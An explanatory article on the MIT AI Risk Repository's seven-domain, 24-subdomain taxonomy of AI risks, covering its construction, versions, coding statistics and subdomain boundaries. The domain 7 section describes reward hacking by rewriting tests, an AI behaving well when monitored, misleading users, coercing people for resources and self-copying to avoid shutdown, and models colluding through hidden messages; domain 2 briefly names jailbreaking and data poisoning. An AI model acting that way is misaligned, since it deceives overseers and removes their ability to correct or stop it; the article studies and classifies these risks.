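# The MIT AI Risk Repository's Domain Taxonomy: seven domains and 24 subdomains of AI risk

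## What the taxonomy sorts and how it was built

The AI Risk Repository is a free public catalogue of the risks that researchers, companies and governments attribute to artificial intelligence. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues introduced it in *The AI Risk Repository* in August 2024. The journal *Patterns* published the current version of their paper, *The AI risk repository*, on 30 March 2026. Peter Slattery leads the project at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with nine co-authors there and at the University of Queensland, KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere.

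The repository has three parts. The AI Risk Database lists 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. The Causal Taxonomy classifies those risks by how they come about, and the Domain Taxonomy classifies them by the kind of hazard or harm. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, numbered 1.1 to 7.6.

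The Domain Taxonomy is meant to fix inconsistent vocabulary. People who write about AI risk use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. The AI Risk Repository gives the example of "privacy", which names different harms in different documents. A threat to privacy can mean a chatbot repeating someone's medical record from its training data, which the taxonomy puts in subdomain 2.1, or a government using AI to watch its citizens, which it puts in 4.1. These have different causes and remedies. The source documents also use different general terms, with some listing "risks" and others "harms", "ethical concerns" or "social impacts".

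When MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced the repository, Slattery said he worried that decision-makers would consult incomplete overviews and "develop collective blind spots". The finished database gives this concern some support, since no source document covers all 24 subdomains and the median document covers eight.

### The unit is a description

The taxonomy sorts descriptions of risks. Each entry in the database is a category or subcategory of risk from a document, recorded with a quotation and a page number. Coders compare each description with the subdomain definitions and assign it to one subdomain.

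Slattery and colleagues adapt their definition of "risk" from the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body. They define it as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. This definition is broad because it requires neither the probability of a harm nor its severity, which many specialists combine to define risk. When the database held 65 source documents, only eight of them defined risk, and six of those eight used some version of probability and severity.

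The categories are broad enough that "an AI system trained on poor data" and "an AI system that injures someone" both count as risks, although the first is a condition that may lead to harm and the second is the harm. The authors acknowledge that the database does not separate such conditions from the harms themselves.

The choice of documents also limits what the taxonomy can contain. The team searched the academic index Scopus and seven preprint servers in April 2024, followed citations forwards and backwards, and asked experts for suggestions. They kept 43 documents out of 17,288 records. To qualify, a document had to be in English, propose its own classification of AI risks, and cover more than one sector and place. A framework that covered only AI in hospitals would not qualify, nor would one that covered only unfair decisions.

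### Why there are two taxonomies

A single scheme was hard to build because the source documents classify risks at two levels. Some documents describe how or why risks arise, with categories such as "Diffusion of responsibility". Others list specific hazards and harms, such as "Noisy Training Data" or "Misuse". Neither kind of category fits inside the other, so the repository has a separate taxonomy for each.

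The Causal Taxonomy grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and has three variables:

- **Entity:** whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which the authors take to mean use by end users and not just developers.

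Each causal variable also has an "other" value for descriptions that are ambiguous or cover both cases. A full classification of a risk needs both a causal and a domain coding. For example, when a person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the causal coding is human, intentional and post-deployment, and the domain coding is 4.1, which covers disinformation.

### From six areas to seven domains

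The authors built each taxonomy by *best-fit framework synthesis*, a method that Carroll and colleagues developed in medical research. It goes like this:

1. Collect the published frameworks in a field and choose the one that best suits the purpose.
2. Code the material against its categories.
3. Gather whatever does not fit, look for common themes in it, and change the framework to make room. This can mean rewording a category, adding one, or rearranging the structure.
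4. Code more material against the revised framework, and repeat until it can take everything relevant.

The method is a compromise between coding against a fixed scheme, which is fast but misses anything the scheme leaves out, and building categories from the source material, which is thorough but slow.

The Domain Taxonomy started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. Slattery and colleagues chose it because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their collection, its categories were comparatively comprehensive, and Weidinger's group had already revised them over several publications. The table lists the paper's six areas beside the 2026 domains, with the number of subcategories in each.

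| Weidinger's areas (2022) | Subcategories | Domain Taxonomy (2026) | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | 4 | 1 Discrimination & toxicity | 3 |
| Information hazards | 2 | 2 Privacy & security | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | 2 | 3 Misinformation | 2 |
| Malicious uses | 4 | 4 Malicious actors & misuse | 3 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 4 | 5 Human-computer interaction | 2 |
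| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | 4 | 6 Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 6 |
| (none) | 0 | 7 AI system safety, failures & limitations | 6 |

Three rounds of coding produced most of the difference.

In the first, Alexander Saeri coded 100 risks and discussed the results with Slattery. The most common risks that did not fit Weidinger's scheme were those from an AI system that fails, behaves unsafely or has vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit. Saeri and Slattery added a seventh area for the capability and safety of AI systems, and widened "information hazards" to include security. Other risks fit an existing area but none of its subcategories, so they added new ones, including "race dynamics and competitive pressure" and "governance failure" in the socioeconomic area. Lethal autonomous weapons briefly had their own subcategory.

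Saeri then coded another 100 risks and rechecked the first batch. Weidinger's group had written the scheme for systems that produce text in response to prompts, but many of the source documents dealt with machine learning in general, decision-making algorithms, or hypothetical systems as capable as humans. The team therefore rewrote labels and criteria to cover an AI system's decisions and actions as well as its text. They also say they added AI welfare and rights in this round, reasoning that "safety" could include the safety of AI systems' interests from humans. But their list of categories after round one already includes "AI sentience and rights", so round two seems to have renamed and justified the category rather than created it.

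The third round covered the remaining 577 risks, for a total of 777. After comments from all the co-authors, the team split AI systems' dangerous capabilities (7.2) from their misaligned goals (7.1), which brought the count to 23 subdomains. They also wrote a short definition for each subdomain, and Jess Graham wrote longer descriptions using the risks already coded there. Because the final definitions were written after most of the sorting, they partly reflect where the coders had been putting risks, which may explain why some read like lists of loosely related examples.

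### Versions, and the 24th subdomain

*Repository Update* (2025), by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, lists four versions. The totals below are exact figures from successive editions of the paper, except the one for version 2, which is estimated from the initiative's rounded counts.

| Version | Date | Documents | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
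| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | about 1,100 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

The initiative announced that its last addition contained about 200 risk categories, but the paper's totals rose by only 113. The paper's figure is the better one to cite for the size of the database. The March 2026 article describes version 4.

The paper describes three rounds of revision, ending with 23 subdomains. The remaining one, 7.6 (multi-agent risks), covers dangers from AI systems interacting with one another and was almost certainly added in version 3. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists a new multi-agent subdomain among the updates that took the collection to 65 documents, and attributes it to recent research on how AI agents interact. That research includes *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues,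 which appeared in 2025, too late for version 2, and which the description of 7.6 relies on heavily. The paper had described a plan to repeat the synthesis as new classifications came in, and this looks like a case where a document introduced a batch of risks that didn't fit well in the existing subdomains, so a new one was added.

Nothing suggests a later revision. As of August 2026, the newest repository update in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its resources was from December 2025. The initiative's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the same seven domains and 24 subdomains as the paper but swaps the numbers of two subdomains. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, so a reference to "4.2" is ambiguous without the subdomain's name.

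### What the percentages count

Each category has two percentages. The *share of risks* is the proportion of database entries that the coders assigned to it. The *share of documents* is the proportion of source documents with at least one risk in it. The two can be quite different, as these figures from Slattery and colleagues show.

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
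| Unfair discrimination (1.1) | 6% | 63% |
| Toxic content (1.2) | 8% | 33% |
| Lack of transparency (7.4) | 3% | 30% |
| Multi-agent risks (7.6) | 3% | 7% |

Toxic content has more entries than unfair discrimination, but only about half as many documents mention it. Opacity and multi-agent risks have equal shares of entries but differ even more in how many documents mention them. This happens because some documents divide a subject more finely than others. A document that lists "toxic content" once contributes one entry, while one that lists hate speech, violence, pornography and profanity separately may contribute four. The roughly 50 multi-agent entries come from about five documents, so a single detailed framework can make a subdomain look prominent.

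The share of documents is therefore the better guide to how widely the literature recognises a risk. Neither figure measures how likely or severe the risk is, because the database does not record either. The subdomain percentages do not always add up to the domain's total, partly because of rounding and partly because the coders assigned some entries to a domain but not to a subdomain.

### The starting framework as a lens

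Slattery and colleagues concede that starting from someone else's framework imposes a particular "lens" on the risks, so the resulting categories may not match how the original documents presented them. A more general objection to risk taxonomies is that people choose the categories and could have chosen others, but a numbered list makes them look like a discovery about the world.

The first six domains keep the order of Weidinger's starting framework and many of its boundaries. Her group's paper files deliberate disinformation under malicious uses, separately from false content without malicious intent, and the Domain Taxonomy draws the same line. The seventh domain, which began as a category for risks that didn't fit elsewhere, now holds 26% of all risks, more than any other domain. About 38% of the database is in categories that the starting framework lacked: the seventh domain, security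 vulnerabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure.

The taxonomy could have had different domains if the team had started from another framework. For example, a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative added to the repository in December 2025, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. A team that started from it could have coded the same entries into four domains instead of seven.

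The method limits the influence of this lens in some ways. The researchers repeatedly revised the scheme where it failed, and the 38% is evidence that the changes were extensive. They also coded each risk by its exact wording and tried not to guess what the writer had meant. Because the database is public and keeps the quotations and page numbers, anyone can check a coding against its source or re-sort the entries under another scheme.

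However, sticking to the wording can also misrepresent a document's view. Many documents hold developers responsible for biased systems but use phrases like "the model generates", so the coders recorded the AI system as the cause.

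## Domains 1 to 5: discrimination, privacy, misinformation, misuse and human-computer interaction

The first five domains mostly cover harms that reach people fairly directly. An AI system may treat people badly, expose their data or mislead them. Someone may also use an AI system against them, or they may come to depend on one too heavily. Slattery and colleagues give each subdomain a short definition and a longer description. The two mostly agree, but the description sometimes covers more than the definition or gives an example that seems to belong elsewhere.

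The table shows how often each category comes up. The last column gives the cause the coders recorded most often, with its percentage of the subdomain's entries. "Other" means that the stated cause is an interaction between humans and AI, or that the cause is unclear.

| Category | Share of risks | Share of documents | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination & toxicity | 14% | 70% | |
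| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% | AI (71%) |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% | AI (84%) |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 1% | 16% | AI (59%) |
| 2 Privacy & security | 13% | 67% | |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 5% | 56% | AI (60%) |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | 34% | Human (78%) |
| 3 Misinformation | 5% | 47% | |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 3% | 37% | AI (87%) |
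| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 1% | 16% | Other (41%) |
| 4 Malicious actors & misuse | 16% | 73% | |
| 4.1 Large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence | 6% | 51% | Human (72%) |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 5% | 60% | Human (76%) |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 5% | 37% | Human (81%) |
| 5 Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% | |
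| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 33% | Human (45%) |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 34% | Other (50%) |

### Domain 1: Discrimination and toxicity

Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (1.1) is unequal treatment of people because of their race, gender or another sensitive characteristic. It usually starts with human stereotypes, which can enter a model through the way people write the software and choose and process the training data. The model can then associate a group with unpaid debts, for example, and a bank that relies on it turns down creditworthy applicants from that group. Misrepresentation covers text and images that demean people. An image generator that draws most criminals as members of one ethnic group would count, even though it makes no decision about anyone.

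Exposure to toxic content (1.2) covers harm to the person who sees or reads it. Developers train language models on internet text, which contains plenty of abuse, and the models can reproduce it. For example, a chatbot might answer an innocent question about a minority group with a slur. The content ranges from profanity to child sexual abuse material, and the effects range from brief discomfort to lasting psychological damage. The category also includes dangerous advice and encouragement to break the law.

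Subdomain 1.2 covers harm from exposure to content, so the main victim is the viewer. A chatbot that shows pornography to a child is a 1.2 risk. A fake pornographic image made to humiliate a real woman belongs in 4.3, because she is the main victim. Intent is less useful for recognising a 1.2 risk, since 64% of the entries there don't make clear whether the harm was intentional.

Unequal performance across groups (1.3) means a system works less well for some people than for others. A language model trained on very little Swahili will probably give Swahili speakers worse answers. They benefit less from the system, have to work harder to use it, or stop using it. The cause is often a gap in the training data or a design choice made without considering some users.

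Subdomains 1.1 and 1.3 are easy to tell apart in simple cases. A recruitment program that marks down women's applications treats women unfairly (1.1), while a speech recogniser that can't follow a Scottish accent performs badly for Scots (1.3). The two are harder to separate when poor performance leads to unfair treatment. Face recognition that makes more mistakes with Black faces fits the definition of 1.3, but the longer description of 1.1 lists misidentification and unjust arrest as examples. Both definitions also mention unequal or unfair outcomes.

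A workable rule is to use 1.3 when an entry describes only lower accuracy, and 1.1 when it also describes a decision against somebody or a demeaning portrayal. The coders used 1.1 far more often, so a vague entry about "bias" is probably coded 1.1.

### Domain 2: Privacy and security

The full title of 2.1 is "Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information". These are three different routes to the same harm:

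- **Obtaining:** someone designs or uses a system to win people's trust and get them to share private information.
- **Leaking:** a model memorises names, addresses or medical records from its training data and later repeats them to a stranger.
- **Inferring:** a model works out something that the user never disclosed, such as a protected characteristic, from patterns in their earlier conversations.

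The subdomain covers company secrets as well as personal data. Company secrets can leak without the model malfunctioning. In the best-known example, Samsung employees accidentally passed confidential material to OpenAI when they used ChatGPT for help with programming.

The word "correctly" in the title of subdomain 2.1 excludes wrong guesses about someone's health or sexuality from privacy risks, though these can also hurt the person. The short definition omits the word, so a coder could reasonably put a wrong guess in 2.1 anyway, or treat it as false information (3.1).

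AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) covers weaknesses that let an attacker get into a system or change how it behaves. Automatic coding tools can introduce flaws into the software around a model, and an attacker may control an outside service the model uses. Attackers can also target hardware. A *rowhammer* attack repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip until bits flip in neighboring cells, which can alter the model's parameters.

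Other attacks target the model itself. An attacker might add doctored emails to a spam filter's training data so that it later lets their messages through (*data poisoning*). Attackers can also make small changes to an input that cause a model to give the wrong answer, or write prompts that get around its safety rules (*jailbreaking*). Risks of these kinds can also fit a second domain.

Subdomains 2.1 and 2.2 overlap when an attacker is trying to steal private data. The longer description of 2.1 includes prompts written to extract personal information, and *membership inference*, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. The short definition of 2.2 includes "data and privacy breaches", so the same attacks fit there too.

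The coders recorded 75% of the risks in 2.2 as intentional, but only 13% of those in 2.1. This suggests that 2.2 mostly covers attacks on systems, while 2.1 mostly covers accidental leaks and unwanted inferences. The best guide to classifying an attack on private data is the harm that the description emphasises. Tricking a hospital's chatbot into revealing a patient's record harms the patient's privacy (2.1), while tampering with it so that it recommends the wrong dose compromises the system's security (2.2).

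### Domain 3: Misinformation

This is the smallest domain by either measure, with 5% of risks and 47% of documents.

False or misleading information (3.1) covers errors that nobody intended. (Deliberate falsehoods belong in domain 4.) Slattery and colleagues list several causes:

- The training data contains mistakes.
- The model's knowledge is out of date.
- The random element in how a model picks its words leads it astray.
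- Developers' fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model's behaviour, teaches it to agree with the user.

The harm has two stages. First, someone comes to believe something false, which already counts as harm because it makes choosing freely harder. Then they may act on that belief. For example, someone might be injured by taking a medicine after a language model gave them misleading information about it.

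The misinformation domain accounts for only 3% of the database, but the 272 experts surveyed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put false information among the five risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years.

Subdomain 3.2, pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality, covers damage to a society's shared knowledge. The main mechanism is the *filter bubble*, in which people see mostly news and opinions that match what they already believe. Recommendation algorithms created filter bubbles before generative AI. The worry is that AI assistants will do so more thoroughly, because they learn more about each user, are involved in more of daily life, and are less transparent. Groups that get different facts may then be unable to discuss a shared problem such as climate change or an epidemic.

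The two differ in scale. A chatbot telling a voter the wrong date for an election falls under 3.1, while 3.2 covers cases like AI-generated content leaving half the country unable to agree with the other half about who won. A single false answer is also much easier to report as an event. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page counts 988 real incidents that software has sorted into the taxonomy's categories. It puts 109 of them in domain 3, including 105 in 3.1, so at most four can be in 3.2.

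The short definition of 3.2 is narrower than its title, covering only "highly personalized AI-generated misinformation" that creates filter bubbles. If thousands of websites published the same careless AI-written articles and readers stopped trusting the news altogether, this would clearly pollute the information ecosystem, but the short definition would exclude it because the articles aren't personalised. The longer description does include it, since it mentions clickbait and general distrust of information and institutions. The short definition also seems to require false stories, which would exclude a filter bubble made entirely of carefully selected true ones.

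The mismatch probably arose because the team settled on this title two rounds of coding before it wrote the definition. Subdomain 3.2 is still the best choice for a risk that fits the title but not the definition, because no other subdomain covers harm to public knowledge that involves no malicious actor.

### Domain 4: Malicious actors and misuse

Domain 4 covers people using AI to do harm on purpose. The coders recorded more than 80% of the risks in each of its subdomains as intentional, which makes it the most consistent of the seven domains. Deciding which subdomain a risk belongs to is harder.

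Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale (4.1) covers attempts to control what large numbers of people see, believe or do. Text generators and voice cloning let a small group produce persuasive messages in bulk and adapt them to each recipient. Surveillance is in the same subdomain because it can serve the same kind of control. Surveillance used to need large numbers of human analysts, but machine learning can link and search personal data much more cheaply. A government could use it to identify its critics and then use AI to censor them. The longer description includes the example of a network of over 10,000 bots, which Slattery and colleagues describe as AI-powered, that spread fake and hyperpartisan news during Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

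Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm (4.2) covers both hacking and weapons. AI can make both cheaper and more accessible to people with less skill. A person who can barely program can get help writing malware, and someone with no training in biology may get help designing a pathogen. Slattery and colleagues cite a small pharmaceutical company whose generative model designed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours in 2022, though the company didn't make them. The subdomain also includes terrorism, attacks on power grids and most risks from autonomous weapons.

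Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation (4.3) covers gaining something at another person's expense. Generative AI makes the imitation involved easy. It can produce a face for a fake profile, a convincing website for a company that doesn't exist, or a copy of someone's voice. According to the AI Incident Database, a scammer contacted a Ferrari executive over WhatsApp in July 2024, using a clone of the chief executive's voice, and said that a secret deal needed urgent action.

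Some of the other examples fit the idea of personal gain only loosely. A student who hands in an AI-written essay gains a grade, but there is no obvious victim. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a former partner may gain nothing except revenge.

Fraud is much more prominent among real incidents than in the literature. The AI Incident Database has 193 incidents in 4.3, about a fifth of those it has classified, compared with 84 in 4.1. At most six are in 4.2, although 60% of the source documents mention it. This isn't too surprising, because the documents list things that might happen, while the database depends on what people report, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn whether AI was involved.

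The aim is the best basis for choosing between 4.1 and 4.3. The word "targeted" doesn't help, because both definitions use it. A campaign that sends every voter a personalised message to influence an election belongs in 4.1, while a criminal who sends one executive a personalised message to steal money belongs in 4.3. When aim and scale suggest different subdomains, aim seems the better guide, so a scam that reaches a million people still belongs in 4.3. A stalker who uses AI to track one person fits neither definition well, since 4.1 mentions surveillance but is about large-scale control, and 4.3 doesn't mention surveillance.

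Phishing shows how easily this goes wrong. It means tricking people into giving away passwords or money, so it looks like plain fraud. But the longer description of 4.1 uses phishing as an example of AI-personalised messages, including ones in the cloned voice of a relative. The database is inconsistent too. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the entries, has phishing in all three subdomains:

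- PromptRiskDB's *AI-Powered Spear-Phishing at Scale* is in 4.1. (*Spear-phishing* is phishing aimed at a particular person.)
- An entry from another document, which PromptRiskDB lists as "AI-driven spear phishing attacks", is in 4.3.
- PromptRiskDB's *Cybercrime*, an entry that mentions phishing messages and cloned voices, is in 4.2.

By the definitions, phishing should normally go in 4.3. Anyone searching the database for it should check all three.

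Because each entry is assigned to only one subdomain, the counts also miss some overlap. PromptRiskDB's *Abuse & Misuse* reproduces an entry that mentions deepfakes, automated cyberattacks and invasive surveillance. The coders put it in subdomain 4.2, so it isn't counted under surveillance or deepfakes.

PromptRiskDB and the AI Incident Database number these subdomains as the paper does, but in June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website had 4.2 and 4.3 swapped. A record should therefore give the name as well as the number, as in "4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

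### Domain 5: Human-computer interaction

The risks in domain 5 can arise from ordinary use, without an attacker or a technical fault.

Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) begins when people trust an AI system more than its abilities justify. A chatbot that talks as fluently as a human seems to understand, so people confide in it and follow its advice. Someone in a mental health crisis might ask a chatbot they feel close to for therapy, and an insensitive or destructive answer could put them in immediate danger. Other people can also exploit this trust, for example by collecting personal data from users who have stopped being careful. Emotional dependence can do harm even if the advice is always good, because people satisfied with AI company may withdraw from friends and family.

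Bad health advice can go in any of three subdomains, depending on whether the description focuses on an answer that encourages self-harm (1.2), a factual error about a drug (3.1), or the user's reasons for trusting a chatbot with the question (5.1).

Loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2) can happen when people hand decisions to AI to save time or money. This can start with what to eat and extend to careers and relationships, until someone is living a life they wouldn't have chosen. People may also get worse at thinking through problems because they rarely practise.

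Some of the people affected never chose to use AI. An organisation may automate its decisions to cut costs, in a way the public can't understand or challenge. The longer description adds widespread job losses to this scenario, although employment has its own subdomain in domain 6.

One way to separate 5.1 from 5.2 is to ask whether the harm would remain if the system were as good as its users believe. The harm from following a chatbot's wrong diagnosis falls under 5.1, because a better system would have prevented it. A person who lets a system run their life gives up control of it even if the system is excellent, so that harm falls under 5.2.

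The test doesn't settle every case, because emotional dependence would also remain with a better system, and that belongs in 5.1. The short definition of 5.1 also includes the statement that overreliance "can compromise autonomy", which is close to the title of 5.2. In such cases, it makes sense to use 5.1 for descriptions of a person's attachment to an AI system and 5.2 for descriptions of decisions the person no longer makes.

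## Domains 6 and 7: effects on society and failures of AI systems

Domains 6 and 7 account for 45% of the entries in the database, and each appears in more than three quarters of the source documents. Domain 6 covers AI's effects on economies, institutions and the natural environment, while domain 7 covers problems with AI systems themselves. The coders mostly recorded humans as the cause in domain 6 and AI in domain 7. The exceptions are environmental harm and AI welfare.

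| Category | Share of risks | Share of documents | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 19% | 77% | |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | 41% | Human (69%) |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 4% | 44% | Human (46%) |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2% | 32% | Human (48%) |
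| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | Human (65%) |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 4% | 27% | Human (55%) |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 4% | 38% | AI (46%) |
| 7 AI system safety, failures & limitations | 26% | 78% | |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 7% | 49% | AI (74%) |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% | AI (90%) |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% | AI (66%) |
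| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 3% | 30% | AI (51%) |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | <1% | 3% | Human (67%) |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% | AI (66%) |

### Domain 6: Socioeconomic and environmental harms

Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits (6.1) is a risk because building advanced AI takes so much computing power, data, money and expertise that a few companies or governments could end up controlling the most valuable systems. Those systems may serve their owners' priorities, and other people may get poor access or none. For example, if a government moves welfare claims onto an AI system, people without a reliable internet connection could lose benefits they are entitled to. At the extreme, a government could use centralised AI to censor and watch its citizens so thoroughly that nobody could remove it from power. The literature is split on whether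 this concentration is intentional, with coders recording 35% of the entries as intentional and 33% as unintentional.

Increased inequality and decline in employment quality (6.2) is mainly about work. AI may take over whole occupations, and the workers most exposed tend to be badly off already. The jobs that remain may be duller, and the threat of replacement gives employers more power. A call-centre worker might accept lower pay because a chatbot could do the job. Slattery and colleagues also include harm to people who help build AI, such as the refugees and prisoners whom generative AI companies have used for small online tasks.

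Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort (6.3) covers the effects of AI reproducing or replacing creative and intellectual work. An image generator that imitates an illustrator's style can take away her customers even if it breaks no law. If enough people use such systems, culture may also become more uniform, because models tend to produce patterns that are common in their training data. The longer description gives the example of a model that uses Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander art in its designs regardless of what the symbols mean.

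Copyright also belongs in 6.3. The short definition doesn't mention it, but the longer description covers developers who train models on protected works without permission and users who extract those works verbatim. A leaked trade secret belongs in 2.1 instead, because it is confidential.

These three subdomains overlap a lot. The definitions of 6.1 and 6.2 both mention inequality, and programming appears in 6.2 as an industry that AI could take over and in 6.3 as a form of creative work. Asking what people are losing helps tell the subdomains apart. If a publisher replaces its illustrators with an image generator, the lost jobs belong in 6.2, the imitation of the illustrators' work in 6.3, and the market power of the generator's owner in 6.1.

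Competitive dynamics (6.4) covers races between companies or countries to develop and use AI. A company that hears a rival is about to launch a product might cut its own safety testing from three months to three weeks. Each competitor may prefer to be careful but fear that the others won't be. In a military race, a state might let AI systems conduct cyberattacks or control swarms of drones before anyone knows whether the systems are reliable.

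Governance failure (6.5) covers laws and institutions that can't keep AI risks under control. Legal principles of responsibility depend on a court being able to judge a human's intentions, so a patient harmed by an automated diagnosis may have nobody to hold liable. New rules also take a long time to write, and companies know much more about their systems than regulators do. This is the only subdomain in which "pre-deployment" is the most common timing (40%), presumably because gaps in the rules exist before a system is released.

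Whether a risk belongs in 6.4 or 6.5 depends on the cause given in its description. An undertested system belongs in 6.4 if the developer released it to beat a competitor, and in 6.5 if the developer released it because no law required testing. Many real cases will involve both causes.

Environmental harm (6.6) comes from the electricity, water and materials that AI needs. Training a model can take weeks on powerful processors, data centres need cooling, and the hardware contains metals such as cobalt and lithium. A typical case would be a data centre that draws heavily on a dry region's water supply. Although people decide to build data centres, AI is the most common cause recorded here because the coders followed each document's wording, and documents tend to describe models as consuming energy.

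Subdomain 6.6 also seems to be the place for harm to animals, although no subdomain mentions them. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, a 2023 framework by Coghlan and Parker, is one of the 74 source documents, and the coders assigned its entries only to 6.6.

### Domain 7: AI system safety, failures and limitations

Subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, covers *misalignment*, in which a system works towards something that its designers or users don't want. This can begin in training. In *reward hacking*, a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, as when a coding assistant rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training but bad behaviour in new situations.

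The more serious scenarios involve systems at least as capable as humans. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, so a system might seek them without valuing power for its own sake. Slattery and colleagues describe how several abilities could combine:

1. The system recognises when people are monitoring it, and behaves well at those times.
2. It misleads its users about its behaviour and goals.
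3. It persuades or coerces people into giving it resources.
4. It uses the resources to improve and copy itself, which makes it hard to shut down.

AI possessing dangerous capabilities (7.2) covers abilities such as manipulation, hacking, political strategy, weapons design and self-copying. Developers may build these in deliberately, or they may emerge unexpectedly during training. A system can also gain them later through a tool or a user. One example is a model that can guide someone step by step through making a weapon.

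Subdomain 7.1 originally included both misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities. The team split it because misaligned goals are about how a system behaves, while dangerous capabilities are about what it could do. Separate categories make sense because a system can have either one without the other.

A model that can design a pathogen and follows every instruction is dangerous if its user is a terrorist, even though it has no worrying goals of its own. A much weaker model could have badly mistaken goals and do little damage.

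The separation isn't complete. The definition of 7.1 mentions dangerous capabilities, and the coders recorded 70% of the entries in 7.2 as intentional, which is strange for a category about abilities. Many of those entries probably describe systems using a capability, and not just having it. A sensible rule is to use 7.1 when the description gives the system a conflicting goal, and 7.2 when the ability would be dangerous whatever the goal. (If a person deliberately uses the ability to do harm, domain 4 may fit better.)

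Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) is plain unreliability. Slattery and colleagues distinguish four ways it can arise:

- **Missing skill:** the system can't do the task, or does it badly.
- **Unfamiliar conditions:** it meets a situation that its training didn't prepare it for.
- **Disturbed inputs:** noise, invalid data or an attacker's changes throw it off.
- **Design errors:** its developers overlooked a bug or left out a safeguard.

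A self-driving car that speeds because its training rewarded short journeys falls under 7.1, since it is pursuing the wrong goal. A car that crashes because it has never encountered snow falls under 7.3, since it has the right goal but lacks the ability to achieve it in those conditions. The causal codings fit this distinction. Coders recorded 52% of the entries in 7.1 as intentional, meaning that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, compared with 5% in 7.3.

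Ethics is harder to place because the definition of 7.1 includes conflict with "ethical standards", while that of 7.3 includes failures in areas that need moral reasoning. The longer description of 7.3 gives the example of a hospital system that schedules treatment efficiently but can't take justice into account. Someone could reasonably code the same system as 7.1, but 7.3 is better if the failure is described as the result of a missing ability.

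Lack of transparency or interpretability (7.4) means that people can't find out how a system reached its decision. The mathematics may be too complex even for experts, or the company may keep its data and methods secret. If an AI system recommends the wrong treatment, a doctor may be unable to spot the error and an auditor may be unable to explain it afterwards. Opacity also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. This overlaps with 6.5, which concerns the rules and institutions around the system rather than what people can learn about it.

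AI welfare and rights (7.5) covers harm to AI systems that might be able to feel pleasure and pain. If such a system existed, a company could make thousands of copies suffer without realising it. The team counts this as "safety" because the word can include keeping AI safe from humans. This is also why humans are the most common cause of risks in this subdomain.

AI welfare is still an awkward fit for a domain about system failures, because a mistreated system might be working perfectly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's one-line summary of domain 7 mentions unsafe operation, misaligned goals, poor robustness and dangerous capabilities, but not welfare. Only two documents mention the subject, and the percentages in the causal coding are consistent with just three entries.

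Multi-agent risks (7.6) arise when AI systems interact with one another. Systems that are safe individually can be dangerous together. The longer description takes three kinds of failure from the report by Hammond and colleagues:

- **Miscoordination:** systems with the same goal choose incompatible ways to reach it. In one experiment, driving models that had learned either American or Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all wanted to clear a path.
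- **Conflict:** systems with different goals compete in harmful ways, for example by using up a shared resource or escalating a military crisis.
- **Collusion:** systems cooperate when people don't want them to. Pricing programs might learn to keep prices high, or models might hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text.

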